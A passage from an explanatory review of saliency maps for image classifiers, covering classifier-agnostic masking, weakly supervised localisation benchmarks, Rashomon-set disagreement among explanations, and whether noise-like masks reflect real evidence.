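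Żołna and colleagues tested how well the masker works on unfamiliar objects. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes into six groups and trained new maskers and classifiers on only some of the groups, with just the latest classifier kept in the pool.

A masker trained without 50 of the classes had a localisation error of 36.7% on those classes, compared with 35.6% for a masker trained on everything. When the masker was trained on half of the classes, the error on one unseen group of 300 classes rose from 37.0% to 40.3%. Part of that rise was not due to the classes being new, since the error also rose, from 36.7% to 38.7%, on a group that was in the training data both times. Training on only 200 classes led to higher errors, 45% to 48% on the unseen groups and 41.3% on the classes used for training.

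The masker evidently learns something general about what objects look like. This is useful for finding new kinds of object, but it doesn't fit well with the definition of a classifier-agnostic map, because the masker marked unseen objects that no classifier in the pool had a label for. It may have become, in part, a detector of foreground objects. Żołna and colleagues themselves warn that the foreground of an image can't serve as a saliency map, because the background can be very important to classification.

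### A remedy for poor maps

In an earlier draft of the paper, Żołna and colleagues wrote that their focus on classifier-agnostic maps "is not our objective per se, it is a remedy". The problem was that maps tied to one classifier tend to be noisy, covering many irrelevant pixels and missing many relevant ones. Other researchers had responded with smoothness penalties, averages over several altered copies of the image, and similar additions. Żołna and colleagues thought these additions hid the problem without addressing its cause, which they took to be the dependence on a single classifier. The 2020 journal version omits the quoted remark but keeps this diagnosis.

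A user might want a classifier-agnostic map for two separate reasons. The first is to see where all the evidence is, which no map of a single classifier can show. The second is that classifier-agnostic maps are cleaner and give better bounding boxes, but this reason would disappear if maps of a fixed classifier could be made equally good.

The experiments only partly support the second reason. CASM's masks were much smoother than the baseline's, with a total variation of 2,500 against 7,000, although neither masker had a smoothness penalty. But the baseline was a weak representative of fixed-classifier methods. Its error was 53.5%, which is higher than the 50.9% Phang and colleagues measured for masks that cover the whole image, though they used a different set of ImageNet photographs. Dabkowski and Gal's fixed-classifier masker had an error of 36.7%, 0.6 points above CASM's.

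That margin is too small to be conclusive. Some researchers crop the photographs before testing and others squeeze them into a square, and Żołna and colleagues found that this choice alone changed CASM's error by 0.6 points. CASM did have the harder task, because Dabkowski and Gal's masker also receives the label of the object to find. When Phang and colleagues later tuned both kinds of masker in the same way, the gap shrank to a few points.

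So a changing classifier is an effective remedy, but not the only one. The argument about missing evidence doesn't depend on these scores.

### The adversarial localization network

Fan, Zhao and Ermon had already trained a masker against a changing classifier in *Adversarial Localization Network*, a short 2017 workshop paper. Their "corruption network" deletes parts of the image to confuse the classifier, while the classifier learns to label the damaged images correctly. They wanted to outline objects accurately and avoid adversarial masks, and made no argument about what a saliency map should mean.

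The corruption network gives every pixel a probability of deletion. A separate procedure divides the image into superpixels, which are small patches whose borders follow visible edges. The method averages the probabilities within each superpixel, then randomly deletes or keeps the whole patch. This gives cleaner outlines and makes fine adversarial patterns harder to produce.

Superpixels alone didn't prevent masks that made no sense to people. When Fan and colleagues froze the classifier and trained only the corruption network, it learned to fool the classifier with such masks, even with a heavier penalty on area. The masks almost disappeared when both networks trained together. Żołna and colleagues reached the same diagnosis with a different network and a different way of building masks.

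Fan and colleagues adjust the area penalty during training. They got their best results when the classifier still labeled about 10% of the damaged images correctly, so they lower the penalty when its accuracy is above 10% and raise it when its accuracy is below. When accuracy is above 10%, they also pause the classifier's training so the corruption network can catch up. Żołna and colleagues rejected an automatic penalty because it doesn't let the user control the maps' average size.

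They list three other differences: their classifier also trains on clean images, their masker shares its encoder with the classifier, and their masks need no superpixels. They also say that Fan and colleagues train the masker with the classification loss, whereas CASM uses entropy. This overstates the contrast, because the corruption network minimises the gap between the highest raw score and the average of the other scores. That gap is smallest when all the labels have equal scores, which is also when entropy is highest.

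Żołna and colleagues report a localisation error of 43.5% for the older method, 7.4 points worse than CASM. The comparison can't show which of the changes helped, because Fan and colleagues used a simple four-layer network and 64 by 64 pixel images, whereas CASM uses a ResNet-50 and 224 by 224 pixel images. Fan and colleagues' scores also require a correct label as well as a good box, so 43.5% may overstate the error in the boxes.

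### Weakly supervised localisation since CASM

Weakly supervised localisation means locating objects after training only on image labels. CASM had the lowest error of the weakly supervised methods compared in its paper, close to the 34.3% of a network trained on labelled boxes. Later methods have much lower errors. GenPromp, published in 2023, adapts a large image generator and was the leading method through 2025, with an error of 25.0%. *TriLite* (Sabaghi and Oramas, 2026) lowered this to 22.1%.

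TriLite starts from a frozen network that learned general visual features from 142 million unlabelled images. A small added module sorts the patches of an image into foreground, background and ambiguous regions. A classifier has to recognise the correct label from the foreground features, and training penalises the module if the background features also indicate that label. These two requirements are close to the masked-in and masked-out losses, and the classifier is trained together with the module, as in CASM. TriLite trains fewer than 800,000 weights on ImageNet, compared with about 900 million for GenPromp.

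Much of TriLite's advantage comes from the general features. The same module had an error of 28.3% with a similar frozen network trained on ImageNet labels. Sabaghi and Oramas argue that training on labels biases features towards the labelled task. Żołna and colleagues had likewise argued that tying a map to one classifier makes it worse, but TriLite goes further by separating localisation from the system's own predictions. It is meant to cover the whole object, whatever the evidence for the label.

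*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on class activation maps, a large family of saliency maps, and describes a similar shift towards large pretrained models. It treats faithfulness and localisation as separate criteria.

Scores from different years are not directly comparable, because the underlying networks and the rules for turning maps into boxes can change the error by several points even when the method stays the same. For example, class activation mapping (CAM), a 2016 method that builds a map from a network's last layer, has an error of 48.1% in the table by Żołna and colleagues and 41.0% in the one by Sabaghi and Oramas.

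In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) gave CAM and five later methods the same amount of tuning and found that none of the five improved on CAM by much. Researchers had been using labelled boxes to choose their settings, which in effect added supervision that the task is supposed to exclude. Choe and colleagues proposed allowing a small, fixed number of boxes for choosing settings. A network they trained directly on those boxes, with ten images per class on ImageNet, beat all the weakly supervised methods they tested.

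Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that even that allowance is too generous. They show that localisation often peaks early in training and then declines while classification is still improving. Someone without labelled boxes wouldn't know when to stop training, and would get noticeably worse maps than the published scores imply. TriLite follows the protocol of Choe and colleagues, so this criticism also applies to its 22.1%.

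Choe and colleagues also prove that image labels may not contain enough information to locate an object. Suppose that a patch of a duck's head makes the label "duck" 90% likely, a patch of water 60% and a patch of the duck's feet 40%. A map that marks every patch above some threshold can't include the feet without including the water. Their theorem is that such a map can locate an object perfectly only if every part of the object predicts the label at least as well as every part of the background.

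Choe and colleagues consider this a defect in the task and suggest adding photographs of lakes without ducks to weaken the link between ducks and water. If a map should show everything a classifier could use, however, the water belongs in it. A method that marks the water would be right by Żołna and colleagues' definition, but could score lower on the benchmark they used to show that their method works.

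## The view that a map should summarise a stated set of accurate models

A saliency map can summarise the evidence used by a set of accurate models chosen by a stated rule. This is a middle position between mapping one classifier, where the result depends on which classifier a training run happened to produce, and mapping what any classifier could use, which depends on a collection of classifiers that nobody can list. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, put the middle position as a question: "What are the possible reasons a good model could have for this prediction?"

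This view starts from an old observation in statistics that many models can fit the same data about equally well while relying on different features. Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. A feature can be any piece of the input, such as an image region or a column in a table. Much of the research uses tables because their features are few and have names.

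### Defining the set

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a Rashomon set as follows:

R(ε) = {f ∈ F : E[L(f, Z)] ≤ E[L(f_ref, Z)] + ε}

F is the class of models being considered, such as all networks with the ResNet-50 design. Z is a random example with its correct label, L is the loss, and E is the average over such examples. The set contains every model in F whose average loss exceeds the reference model f_ref's by at most ε. If the reference model's average loss is 0.10 and ε is 0.02, the set contains every model in F with an average loss of 0.12 or less.

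The choice of F matters as much as the tolerance. In the two-copies dataset, the left-half classifier f and the right-half classifier f′ have the same loss, so any tolerance that admits one also admits the other. But if F contains only networks that use only the left half, f′ is excluded however accurate it is. If the set has only one member, the summary is that model's fixed-classifier map.

Researchers also measure the tolerance from different baselines. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, admit every model whose loss on the available data is at most ε. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, admit models whose accuracy is within ε of the best one they trained. They can't compute the full set for neural networks, so they train many networks and keep the most accurate ones. This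 misses any accurate model that their training procedure doesn't reach.

### The range of reliance on a feature

Fisher and colleagues summarise the set with a range. They first measure how much one model relies on a feature by scrambling it, which means giving each example the feature's value from another example chosen at random. The values are still realistic on their own, but they no longer carry any information about the label. The model's reliance on the feature is the ratio of its two losses:

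MR(f) = (loss with the feature scrambled) / (loss on the original data)

A model whose loss rises from 0.10 to 0.20 when a feature is scrambled has a reliance of 2 on that feature. A reliance of 1 means that scrambling makes no difference. "Model class reliance" is the range from the smallest to the largest reliance in the Rashomon set. Every model in the set relies on the feature if the lower end is well above 1, and none relies on it much if the upper end is close to 1. A wide range means that a model can be accurate without the feature, although some accurate models depend on it heavily.

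In the two-copies dataset, scrambling the left half ruins the predictions of f and doesn't affect those of f′. The range for the left half therefore runs from about 1 to a high value, and so does the range for the right half. Scrambling both halves together shows that every accurate model needs at least one of them. The formula allows this because a "feature" can be a group of features. Taken separately, the two ranges could suggest that an accurate model might need neither half.

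Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the program, so they used criminal records from Broward County, Florida, to study models that predict its scores. They looked for the highest and lowest reliance on race and sex among the models that predicted the scores accurately. They concluded that race, sex and possible proxies for them are probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in their class relies on these features as much as COMPAS does. If so, the range across the accurate models limits how much COMPAS itself can rely on them.

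Model class reliance can't replace a saliency map because it measures a feature's importance over a whole dataset rather than in one photograph. Fisher and colleagues also left open how to compute the range for neural networks.

### Averages, unions and intersections

For a single image, researchers can sample some networks, make a saliency map for each and combine the maps. *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021) does this by sampling network weights from a posterior distribution, which gives more probability to weights that fit the training data well. Each sample is a complete network, so any existing saliency method can produce its map. The classifier-agnostic objective of Żołna and colleagues also averages over a posterior, but that posterior changes with the masker.

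A posterior gives every network some probability, however small, so it has no cut-off like the one in a Rashomon set. In practice it may cover a narrower range of networks than this suggests, because one common approximation samples weights around those of an ordinary trained network.

The maps can then be combined in several ways. Suppose three classifiers all recognise a beagle on a lawn, and their maps give these scores to three regions:

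| | Head | Legs | Grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Classifier B | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifier C | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Union (highest score) | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Intersection (lowest score) | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |

The union marks the grass strongly because one classifier uses it. The intersection keeps only the head, which all three use. The average gives the legs and the grass the same score, although two classifiers use the legs somewhat and one relies most on the grass.

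The three summaries also differ on the two-copies image. The union for f and f′ marks the object in both copies, as a classifier-agnostic map does, and the average marks both at half strength. The intersection is blank, even though each classifier has excellent evidence. A blank intersection can therefore occur even when the image has several good sources of evidence.

With hundreds of sampled networks, a single unusual one could make the union include every pixel or the intersection include none. Percentiles are less sensitive to such outliers. The 95th percentile of a pixel's scores gives a softened union, and the 5th percentile gives a softened intersection, in which a pixel scores high only if about 95% of the networks score it high. Bykov and colleagues call these maps quantile heatmaps. They suggest that a pathologist could use the pixels on which the networks agree to find the clearest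 signs of cancer quickly, then look closely at the areas where the networks are uncertain.

Bykov and colleagues prove that, for gradients and integrated gradients, averaging the maps of many networks gives the same result as making one map of the ensemble that outputs the mean of their predictions. So the average map is also a map of one fixed classifier, the ensemble.

But an average can hide distinct groups among the networks. When Bykov and colleagues clustered the maps for a small picture of trousers, they found seven groups, each with its own pattern. They suggest showing the average for each group and the share of networks in it. For the beagle, this would separate classifier C from the other two.

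### A vote among image classifiers

The largest experiment of this kind on images is by Li, Xiong and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Model Consensus of Explanations and Beyond for Image Classification Models*. They assembled a "committee" of more than 80 public ImageNet classifiers and a second committee retrained to recognise species of birds. For every image, they made a saliency map for each classifier using either LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour when patches of the image are hidden, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over several noisy copies of the image.

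The next step, called voting, averages the rescaled maps. For SmoothGrad, each map is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting its lowest score and dividing by the difference between its highest and lowest scores. Without this rescaling, a network with unusually large gradients would dominate the average.

The bird photographs come with hand-drawn outlines, and the consensus map matched these better than the map of any single network did. Li and colleagues also compared each network's accuracy with its map's similarity to the consensus, and with how well its map matched the outlines:

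| Correlation with a network's accuracy | LIME | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the consensus, ImageNet | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Similarity to the consensus, birds | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Match with the bird's outline | 0.93 | 0.92 |

More accurate networks thus tend to have maps closer to the consensus and to the bird. This is good evidence that the committee's networks mostly rely on the bird, but an average is weak evidence of what a minority of them use. If eight of the 85 bird classifiers relied mainly on the water, they would barely affect the average.

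The ImageNet committee isn't a Rashomon set either, because it includes networks of very different accuracy. Li and colleagues examined five networks more closely. AlexNet, the oldest of these, had a LIME similarity of 0.59 to the consensus, compared with 0.85 for the much more accurate DenseNet161. A committee restricted to the best networks might give a different consensus.

To check whether the choice of committee mattered, Li and colleagues scored 16 ResNets against 20 other committees. The new scores had an average correlation of 0.96 with the original ones. But every new committee contained the same 16 ResNets plus only 10 to 20 other networks, so the committees were bound to be similar.

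### Statements on which every good model agrees

Laberge and colleagues object that averages leave the reader unsure which conclusions are safe. They accept a statement such as "feature 1 matters more than feature 2 for this prediction" only if it is true of every model in the Rashomon set. If the models disagree, the two features remain unranked relative to each other, so the result is a partial order.

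They show the difference with an artificial problem that has four features and a known answer:

y = −8·cos(x₁ − x₂)·cos(x₁ + x₂) + 1.5·x₃ + a little noise

The first term equals −4·cos(2x₁) − 4·cos(2x₂) by a standard identity, so x₁ and x₂ have the same role. x₄ has no effect. Laberge and colleagues trained five small neural networks on 1,000 examples. All five were accurate, with typical errors between 0.47 and 0.62 for a quantity whose standard deviation was 4.91.

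They then asked for an explanation at the point where all four features equal π/2. Here x₁ and x₂ each contribute 4 to the true value of 10.36, so a good explanation shouldn't rank one above the other. The two usual ways of combining explanations both do:

| Feature | Shapley value for the averaged network | Average rank (3 = most important) |
|---|---|---|
| x₂ | 4.65 | 2.8 |
| x₁ | 3.90 | 2.2 |
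| x₃ | 2.23 | 1.0 |
| x₄ | −0.15 | 0 |

Four of the networks ranked x₂ first and one ranked x₁ first, which gives x₂ an average rank of (3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2)/5 = 2.8. The network that ranked x₁ first had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no good reason to let the other four override its ranking. The partial order doesn't rank x₁ and x₂ against each other, but it still places both above x₃, and x₃ above x₄, because all five networks rank them that way.

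Reporting the spread next to the average doesn't solve the problem. Every network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃ and x₄, but the Shapley values of x₁ and x₂ varied more between networks, which might lead a reader to distrust them. A measure of agreement on the ranks had the opposite fault, giving x₁ and x₂ a reassuring 0.87 out of 1 although their order was spurious.

For the beagle, the classifiers agree only that the head matters more than the legs. Classifier C gives more weight to the grass than to the head, so the head and the grass are unranked, whereas the average puts the head far ahead of the grass.

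Laberge and colleagues prove that every ranking in their partial order also holds in the averaged rankings, so their method never contradicts the averages. It omits only the rankings on which good models disagree. One disagreeing model is enough to remove a ranking, so a looser tolerance can only make the partial order less informative. The method also covers only certain types of model, including additive models and random forests. For deep image networks, someone would have to check a sample of trained networks, which might not include a model that disagrees.

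### How much accurate models disagree

If accurate models nearly always gave the same explanation, any one of them could represent the set. Brunet, Anderson and Zemel (2022), in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions*, tested whether this happens on three datasets about credit and insurance. For each dataset, they built two sets of accurate models. The first contained 100 models that differed only in the random seed, which determines their starting weights and the order of the training examples. The second contained the best 3% of 1,224 models with different designs and settings. For every pair of models in a set, they compared the Shapley values that 1,000 people would receive.

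| Share of comparisons, across datasets and two versions of the method | Different seeds only | Different designs and settings |
|---|---|---|
| The top three features, or their directions, differ | 35.6–72.1% | 59.9–83.5% |
| A top-five feature reverses direction | 0.6–20.1% | 19.5–62.7% |

A reversal occurs when one model counts a feature in the applicant's favour and the other counts it against them. Brunet and colleagues show that, in linear models, correlated features make reversals more likely. In the extreme case, two features are always equal, so the formulas x₁, x₂ and 2x₁ − x₂ give identical predictions. But the second feature gets no credit in the first formula, all of it in the second and negative credit in the third.

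Models that agree on a prediction can still explain it differently. In two of the three datasets, Brunet and colleagues found almost no relationship between how much the models disagreed about a person's risk and how much their explanations differed. A lender therefore can't find the doubtful explanations by checking where the models disagree about risk.

Some of the disagreement in such studies can come from the explanation method itself. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that popular ways of estimating Shapley values rely on random samples, so they can give different results for the same model and input. Brunet and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same samples for every model.

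The type of model also matters a great deal. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) reports 93,510 comparisons between models with identical predictions on 24 tabular datasets. In 35.4% of them, the correlation between the two models' rankings of features was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, and the disagreement was concentrated in pairs of different types, such as a linear model and a set of decision trees.

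Linear models and decision trees have to divide credit among features differently. In a linear model, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by its distance from the average, whatever the values of the other features. A decision tree can learn that experience matters more for people with more education, and its Shapley values reflect that combination. Thackshanaramana B argues that more data won't remove this difference if the outcome depends on such combinations.

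Earlier results on the effect of more data were more encouraging. *Can we Agree?* (Poiret, Grigis and colleagues, 2023) found that the explanations of accurate models varied widely with fewer than 128 training examples and gradually converged as the number grew. The two findings are compatible, since agreement can rise with more data and still level off well short of perfect.

Spieker and colleagues studied models that predict what a car will do from facts about nearby road users, such as their distance and direction. They measured how closely the models agreed in ranking all of the roughly 40 features by importance, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). A set of 100 decision-tree models scored 0.32, and a set of 32 neural networks scored 0.07. When they counted only the cases in which a model identified the right road user, the scores rose to 0.40 and 0.14. Agreement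 was much higher on which few features mattered most, so part of the low scores comes from disagreement about features that hardly matter.

For images, the most direct evidence comes from Apicella and colleagues, who trained groups of 100 small ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The networks in a group had the same design and differed only in sources of randomness such as their starting weights. On CIFAR-10, the networks in a typical group had nearly the same accuracy, 86.7% give or take 0.4 points. Yet at least two of the accurate networks chose different labels for up to about half of the test images.

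Apicella and colleagues then took pairs of networks that gave an image the same label and measured how many of the highest-scoring pixels their maps shared. The maps differed noticeably with all four saliency methods. Raising the tolerance ε from 0.1 to 3 percentage points of accuracy hardly changed the overlap.

All the networks in each group shared one design, and networks of different designs may differ more. For example, the masks of Trędowicz and colleagues agreed far less between two designs than between repeated runs on one network. This and the tabular results suggest that anyone stating a set should take more care over which types of model it includes than over the precise tolerance.

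### Whether a faithful map is arbitrary

Brunet and colleagues conclude from these differences that if several models meet all of a bank's criteria, the bank can't justify deploying one instead of another, even though the choice affects what it tells its customers. They imagine someone who learns that their existing lines of credit counted heavily against their loan application, then discovers that a trivially different model would have counted them in its favour. The explanation may be perfectly faithful to the deployed model, but the bank chose that model arbitrarily from those that met its criteria.

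*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) repeats this argument for language models, citing Brunet and colleagues. It proposes training models whose explanations use a list of concepts that stays the same across training runs. This makes the explanations of two models easier to compare, but the two models could still use the concepts differently.

Defenders of fixed-classifier maps can reply that only one model in the set produced the decision. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (2022) notes that choosing a particular model locks in a score for each individual. Similarly, when a court assigns cases to judges at random, the reasons for a ruling are still those of the judge who heard the case, and an average of every judge's reasons would not explain that ruling.

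I find no good answer to this reply where the question is why a decision came out as it did.

 

In the beagle table, if classifier C made the decision, the intersection would leave out the grass, even though C relied on that region most. Brunet and colleagues accept part of this point, since they say a faithful explanation ought to change when the model changes.

The bank's arbitrary choice is still worth disclosing. The bank could give the applicant the deployed model's explanation and say how often other accurate models would have agreed with it. Apicella and colleagues similarly recommend that combined maps come with a measure of spread, such as how often each feature appears among the most important.

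The argument from arbitrariness is stronger when people act on an explanation later. Brunet and colleagues warn that an explanation may be useless or even harmful if nobody knows how long the model will stay in use. An applicant who closes some credit lines and applies again next year may face a retrained model that counts the change against them. Advice that holds for all the accurate models would be safer, provided that the next model also comes from the stated set.

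Another option is to deploy the whole set as an ensemble. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) proposes combining models for more consistent explanations. If the ensemble makes the decisions, the average of its members' gradient maps is also a faithful map of the deployed classifier, so the two positions no longer conflict. But an ensemble is still one model among many possible ones. In the example from Laberge and colleagues, the average of the five networks did give x₂ more credit than x₁, although both features play the same role in the formula that produced the data.

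## Is a mask that looks like noise an error or a finding?

Some masks mark scattered specks or thin swirls. Removing these from a picture of a dog destroys the classifier's prediction, but a person still sees the dog. Żołna and colleagues regard such masks as failures. If people can still recognise the dog, most of the evidence for "dog" is still there, and a map of the evidence should have marked it. Many designers of fixed-classifier methods also try to prevent these masks with smoothness penalties and varied fills.

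If a map is meant to describe one classifier, looking like noise isn't a fault in itself. Carter, Jain and colleagues argue in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020) that a classifier may rely on pixels that mean nothing to people. A faithful method should then return those pixels. A method that favours sensible-looking maps could mislead users into thinking the classifier works as they intended.

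### Three possible causes

A noise-like mask can arise in at least three ways:

1. The classifier uses those pixels when it classifies the original photograph.
2. The deletion acts as an adversarial perturbation, a change that misleads a classifier without altering what people see. Cutting out specks leaves dots and sharp edges, and the classifier reacts to these rather than to the loss of the original pixels.
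3. The saliency method misreports the classifier by marking pixels that had little or no effect on the prediction.

In the simplest cases, deleting the marked pixels with two different fills is enough to tell which cause is at work:

| Cause | Prediction with the usual fill | Prediction with another fill |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier uses the pixels | fails | fails |
| The deletion misleads the classifier | fails | recovers |
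| The method misreports the classifier | survives | survives |

A classifier with backup evidence can keep its prediction after losing pixels it was using, which makes an accurate mask look wrong. Some fills also rebuild the deleted pixels from their neighbours, so the prediction can recover even though the classifier used those pixels.

Unlike gradient methods, methods that optimise a mask directly check the classifier's output at every step, so they are fairly unlikely to misrepresent the classifier.

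### The inpainting test

Żołna and colleagues deleted the pixels marked by the masks from CASM and its fixed-classifier baseline, then gave the resulting images to the same 37 ImageNet classifiers they had used to test the masked-in images. They then filled the holes by inpainting, which estimates missing pixels from those around them, and tested the classifiers again.

Most of the classifiers failed on the baseline's masked-out images. Inpainting greatly raised their accuracy on those images but gave no comparable gain on CASM's. Żołna and colleagues conclude that the baseline's masks were adversarial and that CASM's had removed the useful evidence.

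The test shows that the baseline left a lot of evidence behind. Inpainting can only use what is still in the image. If a mask removes specks from a dog's coat, the algorithm fills the holes with fur, but if the mask removes the whole dog, the algorithm fills the hole with lawn. Most of the classifiers scored above 40% on images that had been masked at random and then inpainted, which shows how much inpainting can restore.

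It is less clear that the deletions were adversarial. Inpainting removes the dots and edges, but it also restores something close to the original fur. If the classifiers had been relying on the fur's fine texture, inpainting would also have restored their accuracy. A fill that hid the edges without restoring the texture would distinguish between the two explanations.

Because so many classifiers fail, the baseline cannot have found only a weakness specific to the network it was trained against. The networks may share a weakness, or holes scattered over about half of an image may confuse any network trained on intact photographs.

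### Five per cent of the pixels

Carter and colleagues looked for small sets of pixels that preserve a prediction. Their search starts with the whole image and removes one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose removal least reduces the classifier's confidence in its original prediction. It replaces each removed pixel with the dataset's average value. The pixels that last longest rank highest.

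They applied this to three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 1,024 pixels each. When a network was at least 99% confident about an image, 2.2% to 2.5% of the pixels were usually enough to keep it that confident. Shown alone, those pixels look like a few coloured dots on a blank background. Four people tried to label 100 images from just the top 5% of the pixels and were right 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. They reached 68.2% with half of the pixels, while people get about 94% on whole images.

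The networks had no such difficulty. Carter and colleagues also trained new networks from scratch on images reduced to the chosen 5%, and ran the same tests with 5% of the pixels picked at random:

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | ResNet20 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on whole images | 92.5% | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Trained on whole images, tested on the chosen 5% | 92.5% | 94.8% | 93.3% |
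| Trained and tested on the chosen 5% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| Trained on whole images, tested on a random 5% | 10.0% | 10.1% | 10.0% |
| Trained and tested on a random 5% | 50.3% | 51.3% | 53.7% |

Other networks trained on whole images did poorly on the chosen pixels. One ResNet18 still scored 94.8% on the 5% of pixels chosen for it, but a second ResNet18 trained from different starting weights scored only 25.8% on the same pixels. A ResNet20 scored 29.2% and a VGG16 scored 27.5%.

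The new networks learned from the dots how to label images they had never seen, which they could not have done if the dots were only a trick that worked on one ResNet18. The dots therefore predict the label, which makes them evidence. The three existing networks mostly failed to recognise images from the same dots, so most existing classifiers don't use this evidence, at least not on its own. A classifier-agnostic map should include the dots, but a fixed-classifier map for the VGG16 might leave them out.

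Carter and colleagues call a classifier's reliance on such pixels "overinterpretation". They also found it in a network trained to resist adversarial perturbations. Averaging several networks made the smallest sufficient sets larger, and so did randomly blanking 20% of the pixels in every image during training and testing. The random blanking also raised the ResNet20's accuracy on blurred, noisy and other corrupted images from 69.4% to 75.5%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 1.5 points.

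### Evidence in the pixels or in the choice of pixels

However, the selected images contain information in both the colours and the positions of the remaining pixels. The search chose those positions using a trained network's own prediction. If it tended to leave pixels near the edge for "ship" and in the centre for "frog", a new network could infer the first network's prediction from the positions alone.

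In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022), Rong, Leemann and colleagues made masks for CIFAR-10 images with several gradient-based methods, then trained a network on the black-and-white masks alone. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images.

They did not test the masks of Carter and colleagues, but the cross-training results suggest the same conclusion. A new network's accuracy depended on which network had chosen the pixels, and hardly at all on its own design. Accuracy was about 95% with pixels chosen by the ResNet18 and about 92.5% with pixels chosen by the ResNet20.

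In one case, a ResNet20 scored 94.9% on images reduced to the 5% of pixels selected using a ResNet18, although the same architecture scores 92.5% on whole images. Removing pixels can't add information about the object, so the extra accuracy most likely comes from the ResNet18, whose predictions influenced which pixels were kept.

The random 5% avoids this problem because its positions are unrelated to the label. New networks still reached 50% to 54% on it, about five times the rate of guessing, while networks trained on whole images stayed at 10%. So sparse pixels contain evidence that existing classifiers can't use on their own. It remains uncertain whether the chosen 5% contains nearly all of the evidence in the image, as the 95% figure suggests. Training a network on only the outlines of those selections would help settle this.

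This result also weakens the claim that CASM's masks leave no useful evidence behind. The classifiers in the inpainting test were trained on ordinary photographs, so their failure on damaged ones doesn't show that a classifier trained on the damaged images would fail too.

On ImageNet, the advantage of the chosen pixels is much smaller. Removing pixels one by one would take about 4 billion runs of the network per image, so Carter and colleagues used gradients to remove 100 at a time. An Inception v3 network trained on the chosen 10% of pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for whole images and 64.5% for a random 10%. But the random pixels did better, with 85.4% against 83.7%, when an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses.

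Many of the ImageNet sets are easier to understand than the dots on CIFAR-10 because they show shortcuts that make sense to a person. For a pizza, the pixels trace the plate and the table, and for a giant panda they include bamboo.

### What the search contributes

The dots show what is sufficient for a confident classification when everything else is blank, which is not quite the same as what the network uses in the original photograph. There are more than 10^80 ways to choose 5% of 1,024 pixels, and the search looks for one that keeps the confidence high. On average, the networks were slightly more confident about the chosen 5% than about the whole image. Carter and colleagues distinguish their sets from adversarial examples because the remaining pixels keep their original colours. But the other 95% have changed, so some of the confidence may come from the pattern of dots and blanks.

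The search can also affect where the pixels appear. The ResNet20's chosen pixels were concentrated along the bottom edge of the images, which Carter and colleagues traced to the way their program broke ties between equally unimportant pixels. When they broke the ties at random, the pixels moved towards the centre. The original sets were sufficient, but it would have been wrong to conclude from them that the network depended on the bottom edge.

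### Gradients that mark an uninformative block

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) studies misreporting using a dataset where the informative pixels are known in advance. Each image in the dataset, BlockMNIST, has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the label. The other contains a square pattern of lines unrelated to the label. The digit is equally likely to be in the top or bottom block.

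Networks trained on these images were 99.99% accurate, and blanking out the pattern left almost every prediction unchanged. Yet the gradients of ordinary networks marked both blocks. Shah and colleagues suspected that this happened because the digit's position varies from image to image. When they made a version of the dataset with the digit always on top, the gradients marked only the digit. They use the term "feature leakage" for cases where the map for one image also marks places where the evidence appears in other images.

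For example, suppose an input has ten numbers. One of the first five is +1 or −1, depending on the label, and the other nine are 0. A classifier that adds the first five numbers is always right. For the input (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), the classifier's gradient is 1 at each of the first five positions, even though only the third contains any evidence. Shah and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer can have the same fault on data like these, and they observed it in a trained network with 10,000 hidden units.

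The gradient is correct. A digit drawn over the pattern could change the output, so the network depends mathematically on that block, and even Sundararajan and colleagues' rule (b) doesn't require a score of zero there. But it is a mistake to read the map as showing which pixels led to this prediction, as blanking out the block shows.

In real photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels are informative. Shah and colleagues therefore developed DiffROAR, which makes one copy of the dataset with only the k% of pixels that have the largest gradients and another with only the k% that have the smallest. It trains a new network on each copy and subtracts the accuracy on the small-gradient copy from the accuracy on the large-gradient copy. If the gradients rank pixels well, the difference should be positive. For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and on a ten-class version of ImageNet, it was negative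 whenever k was below about 40%, so the pixels with the smallest gradients were more informative.

Adversarial training, which teaches a network to classify images altered to mislead it, made the results positive. With k at 20%, for example, a DenseNet-121 scored about −5 points after ordinary training and about 15 after adversarial training.

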